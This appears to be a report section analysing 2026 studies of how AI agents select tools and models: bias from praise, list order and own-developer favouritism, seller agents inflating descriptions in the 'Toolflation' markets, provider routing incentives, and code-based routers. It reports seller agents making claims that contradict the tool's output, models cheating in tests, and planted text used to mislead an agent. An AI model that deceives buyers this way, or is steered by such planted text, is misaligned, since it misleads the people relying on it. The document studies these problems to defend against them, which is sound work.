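Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini by asking them to choose between two tools. Adding four kinds of praise that contained no facts raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A checkable specification had about the same effect as a single superlative. When the two listings were identical, both models chose a tool about 72 points more often if it was listed first. In a smaller, exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred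 whichever tool was listed second.

Praise also led the models to choose tools that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a task involving a 300 MB file, where one tool had a 5 MB limit and the other a 2 GB limit. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. But neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language.

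Safety figures could cause the same confusion if one developer reports harms per 1,000 tasks and another reports a percentage. Software should convert them to the same unit before the agent sees them, or show the agent only whether each model meets the floor.

The effect of sales language on a buying agent can also be measured as a price difference. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added a sentence to the description of one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. A claim that 10,000 customers had chosen the product was worth 12.9% of its price with GPT-4o and 1.8% with Claude Sonnet. Most of the models in the study are now old, but the method would work on any agent.

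A hidden discount of 13% would not make an agent choose model C at 40 cents over model B at 10 cents, but it could easily change which host the agent chooses when two sell the same model at similar prices.

### How agents choose among AI models

The tests so far used consumer goods and tools. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could hand parts of a task to any of 11 AI models. For each handover, it checked whether the agent had picked the model with the best record on the skill the work seemed to need.

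| What the agent knew about the models | Handovers to the best-suited model |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Profiles based on developers' claims and public leaderboards | 7.5% |
| Measured results, included in the instructions | 20.8% |
| Measured results, available to look up | 29.5% |

Picking at random would find the most suitable model roughly 10% of the time. Even with measured results available, the agents chose a less suitable model about 70% of the time. This had little effect on their final results, which were about equally good in all four conditions, partly because agents that knew only the models' names rarely delegated any work. Perfect delegation might have raised success by 15 to 31 points, but that is an optimistic upper bound.

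The agents also chose models from their own developer 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a pilot test. The researchers told GPT-5 to get the best results at the lowest cost, and it sent 98% of its calls to itself or GPT-5-mini, although two open-weight models were available. Some of those choices may have been sensible, because the questions were very hard and GPT-5-mini is fairly cheap. A 2026 survey by the newsletter Latent Space found that models asked to recommend a coding agent tended to name their own developer's, but some GPT models recommended Claude.

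Familiarity may explain part of this. According to *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (2025), language models choosing among AI models favored popular ones when shown popularity figures. Without those figures, they relied on prior knowledge and still chose badly. Relying on prior knowledge is a particular problem for safety, because an agent's training doesn't cover safer versions released after it.

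### Toolflation

The rewriting test in the mock shop changed one product's description once. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when every seller has an agent that keeps rewriting its description. The researchers took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from an online store. For each platform they wrote 360 questions, each about one fact for one product or account, such as its price or follower count. They first ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer each question.

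The market then worked in rounds:

1. Each tool's seller agent saw a real sample of the tool's output, every competitor's description and how often buyers had chosen each tool.
2. It could rewrite its description in up to 300 characters. Its only goal was to get selected more often, and its instructions didn't mention honesty.
3. A buyer agent received each question in a new session, with the tools in random order under code names. It saw only the descriptions and a statement that all the tools cost the same.
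4. The researchers recorded which tool it chose and whether that tool could answer the question.

The buyers were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Five models acted as sellers, one in each market. With two buyers and two platforms, this made 20 markets, each with 19 rounds of rewriting.

Claims grew in all 20 cases. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions promised an average of 0.4 types of information that the tool usually failed to return. That average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the seller models, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sellers running on Gemini often contradicted the sample output they had just seen, and by the end about half of what they claimed was missing from it.

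The rewriting also changed which sellers won. These are the shares of choices that went to the tool that could answer the most questions:

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

Under the first four models, buyers' success rate never ended more than 7 points below where it started, and in 11 of 16 markets it ended higher. When buyers moved away from the best tool, they chose other capable tools, and the longer feature lists helped them tell those tools apart. But the best seller often lost business without getting worse, which weakens its reason to invest in quality.

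Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, buyers' success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have given 28%. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%, compared with 35% for random choice. Sellers had copied the most popular descriptions until they were all promising nearly the same things. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart, so for 61% to 79% of questions they took the first one on the list. The list was in random order, so these choices were random too. The worst sellers benefited from exaggerating, since tools that could answer almost nothing received between a quarter and two fifths of the questions.

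Gemini 3.8 Flash also had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but such scores may not predict how a model behaves as a seller. Grok 4.7 cheated in half of its Gray Swan runs, while sellers running on Grok 4.6 exaggerated only mildly. In a shorter rerun on Amazon, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned was enough to restrain Gemini. But the seller writes its own instructions, and a buyer can't make it include that sentence.

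This market sold data tools, so applying the result to AI models is an inference. Someone choosing a model can usually also see prices and test scores, which the researchers deliberately withheld, though test scores can be inflated too. The closest parallel is a safety claim that appears only in a seller's description, such as a claim that a model always asks before it deletes files. If every seller makes that claim, buyers can't use it to choose between models. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish records of what each tool actually returned. A model marketplace could similarly publish how often each model asked for confirmation in audited tasks.

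### When the provider owns the router

A buying agent may be biased, but it at least has instructions from the buyer. When a provider routes requests among its own models, the router may instead serve the provider's interests. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyzes a provider that charges a fixed subscription and has two models, a standard one and a slower reasoning model. Each attempt uses the provider's computing power and the user's time. If an attempt fails, the user can try again or give up.

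Suppose a finished task is worth $1 to the user, and the two models have these invented figures:

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 50% | 90% |
| Provider's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| User's cost of waiting per attempt | 10 cents | 12 cents |
| Provider's cost per finished task | 2 cents | 5.6 cents |
| User's cost of waiting per finished task | 20 cents | 13.3 cents |

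The last two rows show the cost per attempt divided by the chance of success. Both models are worth waiting for, so the user will keep trying until an attempt succeeds. The provider does best with the standard model and the user with the reasoning model. Choosing the standard model saves the provider 3.6 cents and costs the user 6.7 cents. If only the reasoning model were worth waiting for, the provider might still start with the standard one and switch to the reasoning model just often enough to keep the user from leaving.

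The provider can sometimes save more by slowing a model down. A user stops retrying when the wait for an attempt costs them more than the attempt's expected value, which is 50 cents for the standard model. If the provider raises the cost of waiting slightly above that, the user gives up after one failure. The provider then pays 1 cent for the attempt and has a 50% chance of a further loss from the user giving up. If that loss is 1 cent, the provider's expected cost falls from 2 cents to 1.5. The user's gain from each task falls from 80 cents to nothing.

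Mahmood proves that slowing is profitable when the loss from an abandoned task is less than the provider's lowest cost per finished task, which is 2 cents here. With a $20 monthly subscription, slowing becomes unprofitable if an abandoned task creates even a 0.1% chance that the user cancels the next month. The incentive to slow is stronger for long agent tasks. If finishing one costs the provider $2, slowing is profitable unless at least one abandoned task in ten leads to the user cancelling the next month.

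This result is theoretical and doesn't show that any provider slows its models on purpose. It also assumes that users know how the router works and how often each model succeeds. A provider that charges by the token has different incentives, because it earns money from retries and may prefer its more expensive models.

The analysis may understate the problem when it comes to honesty. The provider's router detects failures from users' complaints and follow-up requests, so a model that hides its failures saves the provider the cost of retries. Letting users choose the model, as Mahmood recommends, would help only those who can tell which model is better. Business buyers could also require the provider to record which model handled each request, then check a sample of the work.

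### Moving the choice into ordinary code

A buyer can avoid most of an agent's biases by having ordinary code choose the model instead. The code can remove models below the floor, compute the expected total cost of each remaining one and pick the cheapest. Praise, list order and brand loyalty don't affect the choice unless someone includes them as inputs.

Okamoto, Erol and Riedl (2026), in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows*, describe a router called Topaz that works partly this way:

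1. It uses public benchmarks to score each model on eight skills, such as logical reasoning and tool use.
2. A language model reads each part of a job and estimates which skills it needs, how hard it is, and how much quality matters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user can change this last rating, *q*.
3. Code calculates how well each model's skills match the task, *M*, and its relative cost, *K*. The user sets an overall sensitivity to cost, *c*, and Topaz picks the model with the highest value of *q*(1 − *c*)*M* − *c*(1 − *q*)*K*.
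4. It logs the settings, every model's scores and the winner. A language model then turns the log into a short explanation.

In an example with six customer-support tasks and a medium sensitivity to cost, Topaz used the cheap Mistral Small 3.1 to classify tickets and summarize cases for staff. It used Gemini 3 Pro for the other four tasks. At the highest sensitivity, it kept Gemini only for technical diagnosis.

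An auditor can learn things from the log that the explanation leaves out. Topaz keeps 1 − *c* and 1 − *q* at or above 0.01. At the highest sensitivity to cost, a task with a quality rating of 1, such as technical diagnosis, therefore gives quality and cost equal weight. If the rating were 0.9, cost would count about 11 times as much as quality. Topaz has the language model omit formulas and raw numbers from the explanation, so a reader learns only that the task needed strong reasoning. An auditor with the log could find this jump by recomputing the score. If an agent had made the choice itself, the auditor would have only its stated reasons, which may not be the real ones.

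Code still contains human judgments. Okamoto and colleagues multiply Topaz's skill scores by 0.2, a figure they chose by hand because most models otherwise looked fully capable of most tasks. Topaz also has no safety score, and it inherits any errors in the public benchmarks. The researchers tried it on one example workflow and didn't test whether its explanations helped developers.

### Hiding sales text and shuffling the list

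Some buyers will still want an agent to make the final choice. They can at least control what it reads. In Wang's tests, this is how often GPT-5.4 nano chose the tool that could do the job when the tools differed in a numerical limit:

| | With praise for the weaker tool | Without praise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 49% | 84% |
| Separate data fields | 75% | 88% |

Removing the praise helped more than reorganizing the information, and doing both worked best. A warning that some tools came from commercial partners affected only one of five models. A "Sponsored" label reduced the influence of sales language on four of the five, but sellers' praise for their own products wouldn't necessarily be labeled.

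If sellers fill in the fields, they can exaggerate there as easily as in a description, so the marketplace or the buyer has to measure the values. Replacing model names with codes could also reduce an agent's favoritism toward its own developer, as long as the agent still sees each model's measured record.

Shuffling the list stops any seller from benefiting from always being listed first, but the agent may still choose by position. Buyers in the *Toolflation* markets saw a new random order for every question, and this did not protect them. *BiasBusters* (2025) recommends filtering out irrelevant tools, then choosing at random among the rest. This is fair to sellers and works well when the remaining options are about equally good. Choosing at random between models B and C, however, would cost an average of 25 cents a task and ignore their difference in safety. A buyer should therefore use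 random choice only for near ties, such as two hosts with similar prices and records.

### What to leave to the agent

The main argument for giving an agent discretion is that fixed fields can miss what is at stake in a particular task. For example, a routine-looking request to tidy a folder may involve the only copy of a company's tax records. An agent that has read the files can notice this, while a formula that treats every file task alike will send the request to the cheaper model.

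A buyer can use that knowledge without letting the agent pick the seller. The agent estimates the stakes, as Cloudflare's classifier does for each request, and code applies the rule. For example, if a serious harm costs either $500 or $5,000, its average cost passes the break-even price of $1,733 once the agent puts the chance of the higher cost above about 27%. The code should then choose C over B. The agent doesn't need to see any seller's description for this.

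The estimate should also be absolute. Topaz prompts its language model to rate each task relative to the others in the same job and to spread the ratings out, so in a job where every step could destroy data, some steps would still get low ratings and go to weaker models.

Agents will misjudge some tasks, and an attacker could plant text in a file or web page to make a dangerous task look trivial. The buyer can limit the damage by letting the agent raise the required level of safety but never lower it. A mistaken or manipulated agent could then waste money on C, but it couldn't send a task to a model below the buyer's minimum.
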